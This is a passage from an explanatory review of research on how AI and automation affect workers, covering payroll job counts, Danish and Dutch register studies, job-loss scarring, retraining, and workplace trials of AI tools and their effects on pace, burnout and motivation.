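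SIEPR extended the comparison to 2026. Since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed quintile and 0.85 in the least exposed. Frank's team compared proportional changes, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to. If unemployment started at 2% for the most exposed workers and 6% for the least exposed, for example, those rises would be increases of 39% and 14%. Exposed workers could therefore lose much of their usual relative advantage while both groups' rates rose by about the same number of points.

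EIG also checked whether exposed workers had left the labour force a year later. The most exposed workers were the least likely to leave, and the share of them leaving had been roughly flat since 2022. This measure is closer to a worker outcome than a job count is, because it follows the same people over time. But the survey is much smaller than ADP's records, so researchers can't learn much from it about a narrow group such as 23-year-olds in exposed jobs.

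Other researchers have found signs of trouble by studying how people move into, between and out of jobs instead of counting total jobs. Ahn and Carollo (2026) found that since LLMs arrived, the rates at which people find and switch jobs have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for others. The Center for Retirement Research (2026) at Boston College studied older workers, using the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers’ careers early* reports that people aged 55 and over in exposed occupations now leave work more often than before, and that the increase is in unemployment rather than retirement. ADP's records show no comparable gap in employment for workers over 50. This may be because they cover different firms, but employers could also be replacing the workers who leave, which would keep the count steady.

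### Danish workers and their employers

The studies so far compare occupations that AI could affect, without establishing which employers or workers use it. To find out, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with Denmark's statistics agency to survey workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. The latest round, in late 2024, drew about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. The agency invited people through its registers, so the researchers could match each respondent's answers to their monthly earnings, hours and occupation.

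They then compared workers who had used chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers did not, but they had also earned more before the release. Chatbot use had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. This was also true of people who used chatbots every day or reported saving more than an hour a day. When asked, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

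Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment fell in several Danish occupations exposed to AI, as in the United States. If AI had caused this, the fall should have been larger at workplaces that had adopted it. They found no such difference between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that did not. They calculate that encouragement could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment.

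This is better evidence about AI than a comparison of occupations. But an employer might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to replace them, before it has adopted any AI. Such a firm would count as a non-adopter, and its hiring freeze would make adopters look better by comparison. The records also stop in December 2024, before much of the widening that Brynjolfsson's team observed.

Because the registers cover people as well as jobs, Humlum and Vestergaard could follow incumbent workers after they left a firm. Workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use worked as many hours as comparable workers elsewhere, whether or not they had left. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but there were too few of these users to change the average. It's unclear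 whether chatbots helped them switch or whether people in new jobs have more use for a chatbot.

The survey also recorded changes in work that no register contains. About 17% of users in workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output. Many teachers now spent time detecting AI-written homework, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work of this kind. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Work could therefore change substantially while jobs, pay and recorded hours stayed the same. The survey did not establish whether the changes made people's work harder or better for their health.

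### Where the missing young workers went

The American shortfall consists of jobs that young people would have held if employment had kept pace. Those people may be unemployed, studying, freelancing, or working in less exposed occupations or for firms outside the sample. ADP's records can't distinguish between these outcomes, even though they affect people very differently.

Unemployment among recent US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, so some of those not hired are probably looking for work. Young people's employment also grew in less exposed occupations, but employment totals can't show whether the people hired there would otherwise have become programmers. Someone who took a master's degree because no firm would hire her has never had an exposed job, so she would be missing from EIG's comparison too. LinkedIn data don't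 fill this gap. When Frank and colleagues analysed how long graduates search for a first job, they had to exclude anyone who had not started one within three years, and these may be the people doing worst.

In *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli suggests another explanation, that companies have turned employees into contractors to avoid labour protections and overheads, as they have been doing for more than a decade. If he is right, the workers missing from payrolls are now paid by invoice, and the apparent loss of jobs is partly a loss of job quality, because people doing much the same work have less security.

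Casilli presents this as a hypothesis, and two findings in the Stanford study count against it. First, separations fell, whereas they should have risen if firms were converting existing staff into contractors. Second, the gap in the American Community Survey shrank from 2.2 to 1.9 percentage points when Brynjolfsson's team dropped the self-employed and other workers unlike those in ADP's sample. It should have grown if firms were giving contracts to newcomers they would once have employed. This second test is rough because the survey data stop in 2024, the margins of error are wide, and contractors may tell interviewers they are employees.

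A proper test of Casilli's account would follow everyone who finished a computing degree in 2019 or 2023 and add up each person's wages and contractor income separately in the years after. The account predicts that the later group would have lower wages but more contractor income. The evidence would be stronger if that income came from firms that used to recruit graduates. The US tax authority holds records of both kinds of income, but Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* says that researchers may wait a year or more to use them. Researchers would also have to link the tax records to people's degrees and occupations.

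### Why researchers count jobs

Nobody seems to have tallied which outcomes papers on AI and work measure, so it's hard to say exactly how rarely they follow workers. TechEquity's review sorted 28 studies by conclusion. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) discusses survey and administrative evidence under the heading of employment effects. Brookings says much recent work concerns labour demand, meaning the jobs, skills and tasks that employers will pay for. It calls for more research on productivity, people's willingness to work, and the transition between jobs. Job quality is not a separate item on that list, although the review mentions a study that linked AI exposure to longer hours and lower satisfaction.

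Studies emphasise job counts partly because of how governments organise their data. Exposure scores are assigned to occupations, and public employment figures are available by occupation, so researchers can easily combine them. Following individual workers is much harder. The main US records linking workers to employers are the Census Bureau's Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics data. Equitable Growth explains that they track a person's earnings from job to job but include only the industry, not the occupation. The bureau also asks firms whether they use AI, but it does not link the answers to those workers' records. Most federal sources on pay omit hours and important aspects of job quality, and several also omit independent contractors.

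Brookings warns of "streetlamp bias", the tendency of researchers to study the questions they have data for. They may reach different conclusions than they would if they could study the other questions too. For example, a fall in the number of junior programmers can become well known within months, while nobody knows whether the remaining programmers are working under more pressure.

Private companies hold much of the newer data. ADP supplied its records to the Stanford researchers under an agreement that bars them from publishing the data, though they release occupation-level results every month. ADP also helps fund their laboratory and may review the paper to protect confidential information. ADP anonymises the firms, so the researchers could not find out which ones had adopted AI. They rely on Anthropic for data about how people use Claude. Casilli objects that Anthropic has an interest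 in promoting AI, and that Brynjolfsson's business, Workhelix, sells companies a task-based way to measure AI's impact. These are good reasons to want other researchers to have access to the data, but they don't show that the result is wrong. The pattern also appears with exposure measures that do not come from Anthropic.

Policymakers and journalists want a usable figure, and a job count provides one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and much of the research now tests claims of that kind. Earlier versions of the Stanford study led with an estimate from a statistical model that adjusted for conditions at each firm. The 2026 version leads with the simpler 19% figure, which is easier to explain and involves fewer choices by the researchers but does less to isolate the effect of AI.

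Economic theory may also contribute to the focus on counting jobs. In the standard textbook model, people give up leisure to work in exchange for pay. Spencer (2026), in *Rethinking the economics of AI*, objects that this model treats workers as indifferent to what their work involves as long as the wage is right. If that were true, an economist could learn nearly everything about how AI affects workers from employment and wages.

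Spencer acknowledges that many economists now accept that people value work for more than the money. He cites Brynjolfsson and McAfee's view that work is good for people almost regardless of the job. Anyone who believes that can still focus mainly on counting how many people have jobs. Others, such as Acemoglu and Johnson, want policy to favour good jobs, so they would also need to measure what makes a job good.

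What economists measure probably depends more on the available data than on theory. Humlum and Vestergaard are economists too, and they followed individual people when Danish registers allowed it. They also asked about new tasks and job satisfaction, but their main results are about earnings, hours and employment, because the registers record those.

### The case for counting

Losing a job is one of the worst harms technology can cause workers, and their earnings can stay lower for years. A union or government that learned only about the pace of work and workers' autonomy would miss this harm. Researchers can also use job counts to check claims about AI. Executives may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and workers may not know why their employer stopped hiring.

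Researchers can count jobs quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published results in August 2026 from payroll data that ran to June, while the Census Bureau's linked records take four to six months to become available. Speed matters because AI is changing fast, although Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* that monthly job figures show what happened but not why. Household surveys can represent a whole country, including people no workplace study would reach. Counts are also fairly easy to compare across countries. The fall in early-career employment in Denmark meant much more to researchers because they could compare it with the fall in the United States.

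Research that begins with a firm's existing staff also misses people who were never hired, but their absence shows up in job counts. In the claims office, researchers could interview all 100 workers and trace everyone who had left, yet never meet someone looking for a junior post that the insurer no longer offers. If the Stanford findings are right, these young people are most of those affected so far, and researchers noticed them only by counting jobs.

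## Records that follow individual workers through automation and job loss

Researchers can often find out what happened to people after they had a job by linking employers' wage reports to benefit records. It is harder to work out what would have happened to them if their employer had never automated.

Economists often use event studies to estimate how automation or job loss affects workers' earnings. They take a dated event, such as a firm installing new machinery, and compare affected workers' earnings before and after it with those of similar workers whom it hasn't affected, or hasn't affected yet. The estimate depends a lot on how they choose the similar workers.

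### Dutch firms that automated

The best example of research using such records is *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025), which links a survey of Dutch firms to government records on their workers. Economists had previously studied mainly how automation affected firms, industries and regions. The survey records how much each firm pays outside specialists for automation, including self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The researchers can't tell which technology a firm bought, but they can study shops and offices as well as factories.

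The 2020 draft by Bessen and colleagues explains the method in detail. It uses records from 2000 to 2016 on 35,567 firms, which together employed about 5 million people a year. Firms tend to automate in bursts, so the researchers looked for years in which spending jumped. A firm had an automation event if:

automation spending in that year / average annual operating costs ≥ 3 × the firm's usual share

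The usual share is the average for the firm's other years. A firm that normally spends 0.4% of its costs on automation would need to spend at least 1.2% in one year to qualify. If a firm had several qualifying years, the researchers used the largest. About 29% of firms had at least one.

The researchers then followed workers who had been at a firm for at least three years before its automation event. They compared these workers with equally long-serving workers at firms whose own automation event came at least five years later, so a firm that automated in 2003 was compared with firms that automated in 2008 or later. They also matched workers by sector, calendar year and earlier pay.

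Firms that never had an event would have made a worse comparison. Employment at automating firms grows about two percentage points a year faster than at other firms, so their workers might have done better anyway. By comparing early automators with late ones, the researchers avoid much of this problem. The effect for each year is then:

effect = change in earnings at firms automating now − change in earnings at firms automating later

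The estimates measure the effect of AI or any other technology only if the two groups' earnings would have moved in parallel without the event. Their earnings did move in parallel in the three years before it. The estimates barely changed when the researchers dropped firms that had merged, split or restructured, but shrank somewhat when they dropped firms with a new top earner, which might mean new management. In some of those firms, a new boss may have both bought the technology and pushed people out for other reasons.

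In their published study, Bessen and colleagues found that the average incumbent worker lost a total of 9% of one year's earnings over five years. More workers left their employers than otherwise would have, but the researchers attribute the loss mainly to fewer days worked. Older workers, workers with a medium level of education and those at smaller firms lost more.

The draft estimated the loss at 10% and broke it down by year. The annual loss grew from about 1% of annual earnings in the year of the event to 3% four years later, so a study that stopped after one year would have missed most of it. By the fourth year, 12.5% of workers at automating firms were leaving each year, compared with 8.8% in the other group. Dutch employers find it costly to dismiss permanent staff, which may be why the departures came gradually.

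Workers at automating firms spent about 13 more days out of work over the five years. That is less than 4% of a year, so lost days don't seem to explain the whole loss in earnings. Small falls in daily pay may explain some of the rest, although the researchers found no strong evidence of them. The records don't include hours worked, so the researchers couldn't distinguish lower hourly pay from shorter working days.

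Benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings. Four years after the event, the early retirement rate was 0.3 percentage points higher than the comparison group's 1.7%. People who had joined the firm less than three years before the event lost no earnings on average. They may have adapted more easily, or the firm may have hired them with the new technology in mind.

When the researchers repeated the analysis for jumps in spending on computers, they found no loss of earnings, which suggests that investment in technology doesn't always push workers out. It's not obvious which result is the better guide to AI. A chatbot that a clerk uses to draft letters seems more like a computer, while a system that sorts claims without the clerk seems more like the automation in the study.

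### How the losses are shared

A 9% loss sounds bearable. For workers earning €40,000 a year, it comes to €3,600 over five years:

€40,000 × 0.09 = €3,600

But this is an average over everyone who was at the firm, including those who kept their jobs and lost nothing. If, purely for illustration, the whole loss fell on one worker in ten, the average would be the same, but each of those workers would lose €36,000, nearly a year's pay.

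The published figure doesn't show how concentrated the losses were. They came largely when workers left the firm, so they were probably far from equal. This matters for policy because a small pay rise for everybody would do little for a worker who lost €36,000.

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, tried to measure this concentration in the United States. They used Social Security earnings records from 1978 to 2016, linked to a household survey that recorded people's occupations. Because they had no data on what each employer bought, they compared the wording of important patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to sort the tasks into routine and non-routine, then treated a technology as labour-saving if it resembled a job's routine tasks and labour-augmenting if it resembled the non-routine ones.

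The researchers compared workers of similar age and past earnings whose occupations and industries had seen different amounts of relevant invention. Workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to labour-saving technology earned 2.2% to 2.9% less over the next five years than similar workers at the median. For comparison, average five-year earnings growth fell by 5.2 percentage points from peak to trough in the Great Recession.

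The same increase in exposure also raised a worker's chance of losing their job from about 17% to 18%. People who lost their jobs earned roughly 60% less afterwards, so this small rise in risk accounts for about half of the average decline. This supports the idea that a minority of workers bears much of the loss. However, the records don't show why people left, so Kogan and colleagues counted someone as losing their job if they changed employer and their earnings growth that year was in the lowest fifth. This definition includes some people who chose a lower-paid job, and it guarantees that everyone counted had poor earnings growth.

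When the researchers looked at average pay in each occupation and industry instead of following individual workers, they found a decline of only about 0.4%. The two measures cover slightly different periods, but they probably differ mainly because average pay also reflects changes in who holds the jobs, as in the payroll records.

Employment rose in jobs affected by labour-augmenting technology, and newcomers earned 2.4% to 4.1% more than similar incumbents had earned before. But incumbents in these jobs lost 1% to 1.7% of their earnings. The best-paid 5% within an occupation and industry lost 4.6%, while those paid below the median lost almost nothing. Kogan and colleagues suggest that the best-paid workers had become experts in the old technology and that much of this expertise lost its value. This explanation fits the pattern well, though they couldn't observe workers' skills directly.

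A technology can therefore help an occupation while harming many people already in it. It can also benefit other workers. When an industry saw more invention overall, earnings rose across its workforce, after allowing for each worker's direct exposure.

### Robots and the workers beside them

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, also studied Dutch firms to find out which workers within a firm gain from robots and which lose. They used customs and trade records to identify firms that imported industrial robots between 2009 and 2020. Only 218 of the 46,914 firms did, but these were large. They increased output by about 15% and total hours worked by about 4% relative to similar firms.

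Acemoglu and colleagues divided workers into those whose tasks robots could take over and everyone else. No definition of a directly affected worker was perfect, so they tried three. They also estimated the effects on hourly pay in two ways, only one of which compared each worker's pay with their own earlier pay. The figures are approximate percentage changes.

| Definition of directly affected workers | Directly affected | Other workers | Directly affected, same person over time | Other workers, same person over time |
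|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine blue-collar jobs | −5.4 | +3.4 | −0.8 | +1.5 |
| Jobs with tasks robots can do | −6.1 | +3.2 | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| Low education | −6.9 | +4.9 | −1.3 | +1.8 |

Differences between people explain much of the pattern in the first pair of columns, where one group has large losses and the other has gains. Firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots couldn't do. When the researchers followed the same person over time, the gains for other workers fell by roughly half or more. The losses for directly affected workers shrank even further, and the margins of error on all three include zero.

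Robots still harmed these workers, whose pay fell behind that of colleagues at the same firm in the same year by 2.3% to 3.4%. These estimates are clearly different from zero, so the evidence for a widening pay gap is stronger than the evidence for an outright pay cut.

The two Dutch studies also found different kinds of harm. Bessen and colleagues found that people worked fewer days, while Acemoglu and colleagues, who studied robots, found clearer effects on pay than on employment. The studies covered different technologies and used different comparison groups. The robot study kept people in its employment figures for only one year after they became unemployed, so it would miss much of the loss to somebody who never worked again. It found that hours worked fell at firms that didn't buy robots when their competitors bought them.

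None of these records show what happened to the health of the people who kept their jobs, or whether they had to work faster.

### After people lose their jobs

Studies that start with people who have lost their jobs do not average their losses with the outcomes of those who stayed. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs published one such study, covering four decades, in April 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that they used government surveys that had followed more than 20,000 Americans, one group born in the 1950s and 60s and another in the 1980s. They identified the occupations that technology had shrunk most in each decade and looked at people who lost jobs in them.

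Over the ten years after workers lost a job in an occupation that technology is shrinking, their real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and by 5 points less than those of other people who had lost one. About half of the gap therefore seems to come with losing any job, and the rest with losing one in a shrinking occupation. These workers also took about a month longer to find work, and many moved into more routine jobs that needed fewer analytical and social skills. A recession added about three weeks to their disadvantage in time spent unemployed.

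Younger workers, graduates and people in cities lost about half as much as others. Lichtenberg presents this as a surprise, given how much people worry about AI's effects on new graduates. But the young people in the Goldman study had already had jobs, and the payroll studies suggest that not being hired in the first place is the bigger problem for young workers now.

The study is also about older technology. The headline of Wallace's CNN report, *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment*, applies the findings to AI, but the workers in the data lost their jobs to whatever was shrinking their occupations from 1980 onwards. Their experience may be a good guide to what AI will do, but the study doesn't measure AI's effects.

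A 2026 survey of 1,000 American workers who had lost jobs in the previous five years focused more directly on AI and had more encouraging results. Workers who blamed AI for their job loss were more likely than the others to have found new work, and they had found it faster.

This seems to contradict the Goldman study, possibly because the two define their groups very differently. Goldman's economists used occupations to decide who had been displaced by technology, while the survey relied on workers' own judgement, which can be wrong. Those who blamed AI were more likely to work in computing, live in cities and know a lot about AI, and such people probably find jobs more easily regardless of why they lost their last one. How quickly workers find a job also doesn't show how much it pays.

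### Retraining

Governments often offer retraining to people who lose their jobs. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined whether retraining helps people from occupations exposed to AI. The researchers collected records of 1.6 million training spells under the main US federal programme from 2012 to 2023 and matched each trainee to a similar person who had received only help finding a job.

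Trainees from highly exposed occupations gained about $1,470 a quarter, or around $5,900 a year, relative to people who only had help with their job search. These trainees had typically earned about $40,000 a year before. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more. Those who left highly exposed jobs and trained for other AI-intensive occupations gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than those who trained for more general work. A clerk worried about AI might therefore do better to train for more general work than to follow the common advice to move towards AI.

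These gains are compatible with the lasting losses that Goldman's economists found. The economists compared displaced workers with people who had never lost a job, while Hyman and colleagues compared jobseekers with each other. Suppose a clerk earned $10,000 a quarter before losing her job and would earn $7,500 in the job she could get without training. If training raises that to $8,970, she gains $1,470 a quarter but still earns $1,030 less than before.

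The size of the gain is also uncertain. Only about 22% of the training records included the necessary occupation codes, and the final sample had about 108,000 spells. Hyman and colleagues kept only people with earnings in all three quarters before the programme and all three after it. This lets them compare pay among people with jobs, but it excludes anyone who trained and then couldn't find work, so a jobseeker can't use the results to judge her overall chances. Caseworkers also decide who gets training, and they may choose people who would have done well without it, for reasons that matching on recorded characteristics doesn't capture.

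Most of these people trained before ChatGPT existed, and the gains came mainly in the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that employers take more notice of training when they have fewer applicants. If AI reduced hiring across many office occupations at once, the same courses might be worth much less.

### Who could cope with losing a job

Researchers can also combine findings on job loss with exposure scores to estimate which workers would find it hardest to recover. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) built an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations, covering about 96% of the US workforce. Manning had also worked on the original *GPTs are GPTs* scores.

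The index has four parts, which the researchers put on a common scale:

- **Savings:** how much money workers in the occupation could get at quickly, after debts.
- **Skills:** how useful the occupation's skills are in other jobs, taking account of which jobs are likely to grow.
- **Location:** whether workers live in densely populated areas, where there are more employers.
- **Age:** how many of the workers are 55 or older.

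Each part has some support from earlier research. For example, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that, among people who lost jobs in the Great Recession, those aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work afterwards than those aged 35 to 44.

About 37.1 million people work in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, such as software developers, lawyers and financial managers. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and about 86% of them are women. Most are office clerks, secretaries, receptionists or medical secretaries. They tend to have modest savings and skills that are less useful elsewhere, and they make up a larger share of workers in small college towns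 and state capitals.

This seems a better basis for deciding whom to help than exposure alone, since a lawyer and a receptionist might have similar exposure scores but very different prospects after losing a job. But the 6.1 million figure depends on the researchers' cutoff for "low" capacity, which was the bottom quarter. If the cutoff were the median, the figure would be 10.6 million. The figure is also not a forecast that any of these people will lose their jobs.

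The index also scores occupations rather than individual workers. Manning and colleagues give the example of two computer network architects who get the same high score, a 30-year-old with varied experience in San Francisco and a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small firm in a smaller market. Averages can also hide differences in the patent study, where the workers who lost most from labour-augmenting technology were the best paid within their occupations. They may have had more savings to draw on, but they also had more pay to lose.

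Manning and colleagues point out that most of the evidence behind the index comes from local job losses, where workers could move into related occupations that were not in decline. Having the skills to work as a receptionist helps a secretary little if AI is reducing employment in both jobs.

### Generative AI in the registers

Several Nordic countries keep registers detailed enough to study generative AI, but the studies so far disagree. In Sweden, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% by early 2025, relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers, while employment of workers over 50 had risen by 1.3% on the same measure. In Norway, Facius and Iacono's *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* made a similar comparison within firms, using records up to March 2025, and found no robust evidence that young workers were losing out. Finnish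 researchers also found no displacement. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that using chatbots had no detectable effect on people's earnings.

It's hard to see why AI would affect young workers in Sweden but not in Norway. The Swedish result may partly reflect something other than AI, since the countries' economies differ, as do the studies' exposure measures and statistical tests. Job advertisements in Sweden began to fall when interest rates rose, seven months before ChatGPT's release.

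Where researchers find a decline in employment, it comes mostly from reduced hiring. ProMarket, an economics publication, reports this pattern in Sweden and in an American study by Hosseini and Lichtinger, which used CVs and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers. In the American study, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, while senior employment hardly changed.

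The Swedish and Norwegian comparisons use records on individuals, but mainly to count how many people of each age employers have in each kind of job, so they are closer to the payroll studies than to Bessen's. To repeat his team's study for generative AI, researchers would need to know when each firm adopted it. They might not be able to tell from spending, because a firm can start using chatbots for a small monthly fee, without the jump in costs that marked the Dutch automation events. They would probably have to ask employers or workers instead, as Humlum and Vestergaard did.

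Researchers would also have to wait, because the losses in the Dutch study were three times as large in the fifth year as in the first, and a firm that adopted AI in 2024 won't have five years of records until the end of 2028.

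## Workplace trials: what happens to the work as well as the output

In a workplace trial, researchers know exactly who got an AI tool and when, which registers rarely record. Usually a lottery decides who gets it. Suppose the claims office gives an AI tool to 50 of its 100 clerks, chosen at random. The two groups should be alike on average in skill, age and motivation, so if they later differ by more than luck would explain, the tool probably caused the difference.

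Not everyone who gets access to a tool uses it, so researchers often estimate two effects:

effect of access = average outcome with access − average outcome without access

effect of use = effect of access / share of those with access who use the tool

If access to the tool saves the 50 clerks an average of one hour a week, but only half of them use it, the users save an average of two hours each. This assumes that access makes no difference to clerks who don't use the tool. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, the office raised targets for everyone with access.

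Some employers instead roll the tool out to everyone in stages, and researchers compare the people who have it with those still waiting. Bessen's team made a similar comparison between Dutch firms that automated early and late. This design is weaker than assigning the tool by lottery if managers decide who goes first, because they may pick their best people.

Both designs detect only differences between the groups. If the office speeds up the work of all 100 clerks because the trial is going well, the comparison will show no effect on pace, even though everybody's job has become harder.

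Most trials measure speed and quality, probably because these are the easiest to measure. Customer service software already records how long each chat took and how the customer rated it, whereas researchers have to ask workers about stress or boredom. Employers deciding whether to buy a tool also want to know about its effect on speed and quality.

### Faster chats and busier agents

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a trial they ran with the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. They randomly assigned an AI assistant to some of the agents who handle returns and refunds by chat. The assistant drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Agents could use, edit or ignore the drafts. On average, the assistant made chats shorter and raised customers' ratings, but customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem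 within three days.

The weakest agents gained most. Among the fifth of agents with the highest ratings before the trial, ratings fell and more customers returned with the same problem. These top agents used the assistant less than their colleagues and were more sceptical of it, so they probably weren't relying on it too much. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once. When the top agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each customer in the later stages of a chat and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted routines that already worked.

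This could also affect pay. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes another Alibaba trial, in which workers' pay for the chats they handled themselves depended on the number of chats multiplied by a quality bonus. If similar rules applied in the first trial, the assistant could have reduced the pay of some of the best workers.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of this kind of work, used a staggered rollout among 5,172 customer-support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software firm. The firm introduced an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people were available to train agents to use it, so members of the same team got access at different times.

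Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the most skilled gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. The agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. When it broke down, they were still more productive than before they had it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely.

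Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no direct measure of stress or job satisfaction, but they looked for signs of both. Customers' messages to agents became more positive by about half a standard deviation. Customers also asked to speak to a manager almost 25% less often, from a baseline of about 6% of chats. Many customers swear at support agents or type in capitals, so these changes probably made the job more pleasant.

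Agents with access to the assistant were also less likely to leave. Among those with less than six months' experience, access was associated with a fall in turnover of about 10 percentage points, from a baseline of 25%. This evidence is weaker than the productivity result. The researchers could compare an agent's speed with the same agent's earlier speed, but a person leaves a job only once, so they had to compare turnover between different people. Managers chose who got the assistant, and they may have favoured agents they expected to stay.

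The productivity figures also contain a possible sign of work intensification. Before the assistant arrived, agents handled 2.4 chats an hour and each chat lasted 43 minutes. With it, they handled about 2.77 an hour, and each lasted about 39.3 minutes. A rough calculation gives the average number of chats an agent had open at any moment:

chats open = chats per hour × hours per chat

This rises from about 1.72 to 1.81, or roughly 5%. Agents must have been handling more chats at once, taking shorter gaps between them, or both. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond describe this as more effective multitasking. They may be right, since the assistant also made each chat easier. But nobody seems to have asked the agents, who might describe it differently at the end of a night shift.

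### Hours and exhaustion

Office workers did save some time in a larger trial. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms for six months and randomly gave half of them an AI tool built into their email, document and meeting software. About 80% of those with access used it. An earlier version of the paper reported that in the second three months these users spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. If the tool made no difference to the other 20%, everyone with access saved an average of about 1.6 hours a week on email.

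The researchers found no change in the number or mix of tasks people did. Workers changed habits they could change alone, but not those that needed colleagues to change too. It's encouraging that they worked less in the evenings or at weekends, especially as some national data link AI exposure to longer hours. However, six months may be too short for managers to notice that people have spare time and give them more to do. Researchers observing workplaces have seen this kind of workload growth.

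Researchers have studied exhaustion most in medicine, where hospitals are buying "ambient scribes", AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) followed 263 clinicians at six American health systems. The burnout rate among those in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe.

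The study compared the same clinicians before and after they started using an AI scribe, and did not randomly assign who got one. Clinicians may be most eager to try a scribe when they are unusually exhausted, and many of them would feel better a month later anyway. They may also enjoy the scribe for the first few weeks just because it is new.

A 2026 pilot at one medical group, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, found no significant change in burnout. It also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on workers' estimates of the time they save. Most clinicians reported saving hours each week on records outside clinic time, but computer logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on writing notes, or just over an hour in a five-day week. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the logs covered only heavy users and a different kind of time. Still, a hospital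 that booked extra patients based on the survey could leave its doctors with less time than before.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies with 2,885 participants. Three of them compared burnout before and after clinicians began using an AI scribe. Across those three, the odds of burnout roughly halved (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). But the review's expected range for the odds ratio in a new setting was 0.06 to 3.82, so burnout there could fall sharply or rise a lot. Most of the scribe studies involved volunteers and lasted three months or less.

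Results were less favourable for medical AI tools that read scans or issue alerts, which had mixed effects on workload and sometimes increased it. Gong and colleagues suggest that clinicians who no longer have to produce something may have to check the AI's work instead, which can be just as tiring. This is plausible, but none of the 21 studies measured the burden of checking with a validated questionnaire.

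### Enjoyment during the task and afterwards

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) measured how people felt while working with AI. They randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4, during a one-day online workshop. Participants developed product ideas for their own business units. They rated their enthusiasm, energy, excitement, anxiety, frustration and distress before and after the task.

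The table gives changes in these feelings, in standard deviations, compared with people who worked alone without AI. The last column adjusts for business unit, day, and differences between participants, including seniority and earlier use of AI.

| | Positive feelings | Negative feelings | Negative feelings, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.27 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| Alone with AI | +0.46 | −0.23 | −0.26 |
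| Pair with AI | +0.64 | −0.24 | +0.16 |

The rise in positive feelings held up in every version of the analysis, as did the fall in negative feelings among people working alone with AI. The fall in negative feelings among pairs with AI disappeared after adjustment, so the evidence that AI made teamwork less frustrating is weak.

People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. But participants with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely to think their work was among the best 10%. Many kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. They may have been unsure how much of the work was theirs, although the researchers didn't test this.

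Wu and colleagues (2025) kept measuring after the AI-assisted task had ended, and their result was less positive. In four experiments, more than 3,500 people did set tasks such as drafting emails or writing performance reviews. An article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership summarises the results. AI improved the work, but when people moved on to a different task without AI, their intrinsic motivation (wanting to do the task for its own sake) fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Motivation and boredom stayed about the same among people who had worked without AI throughout.

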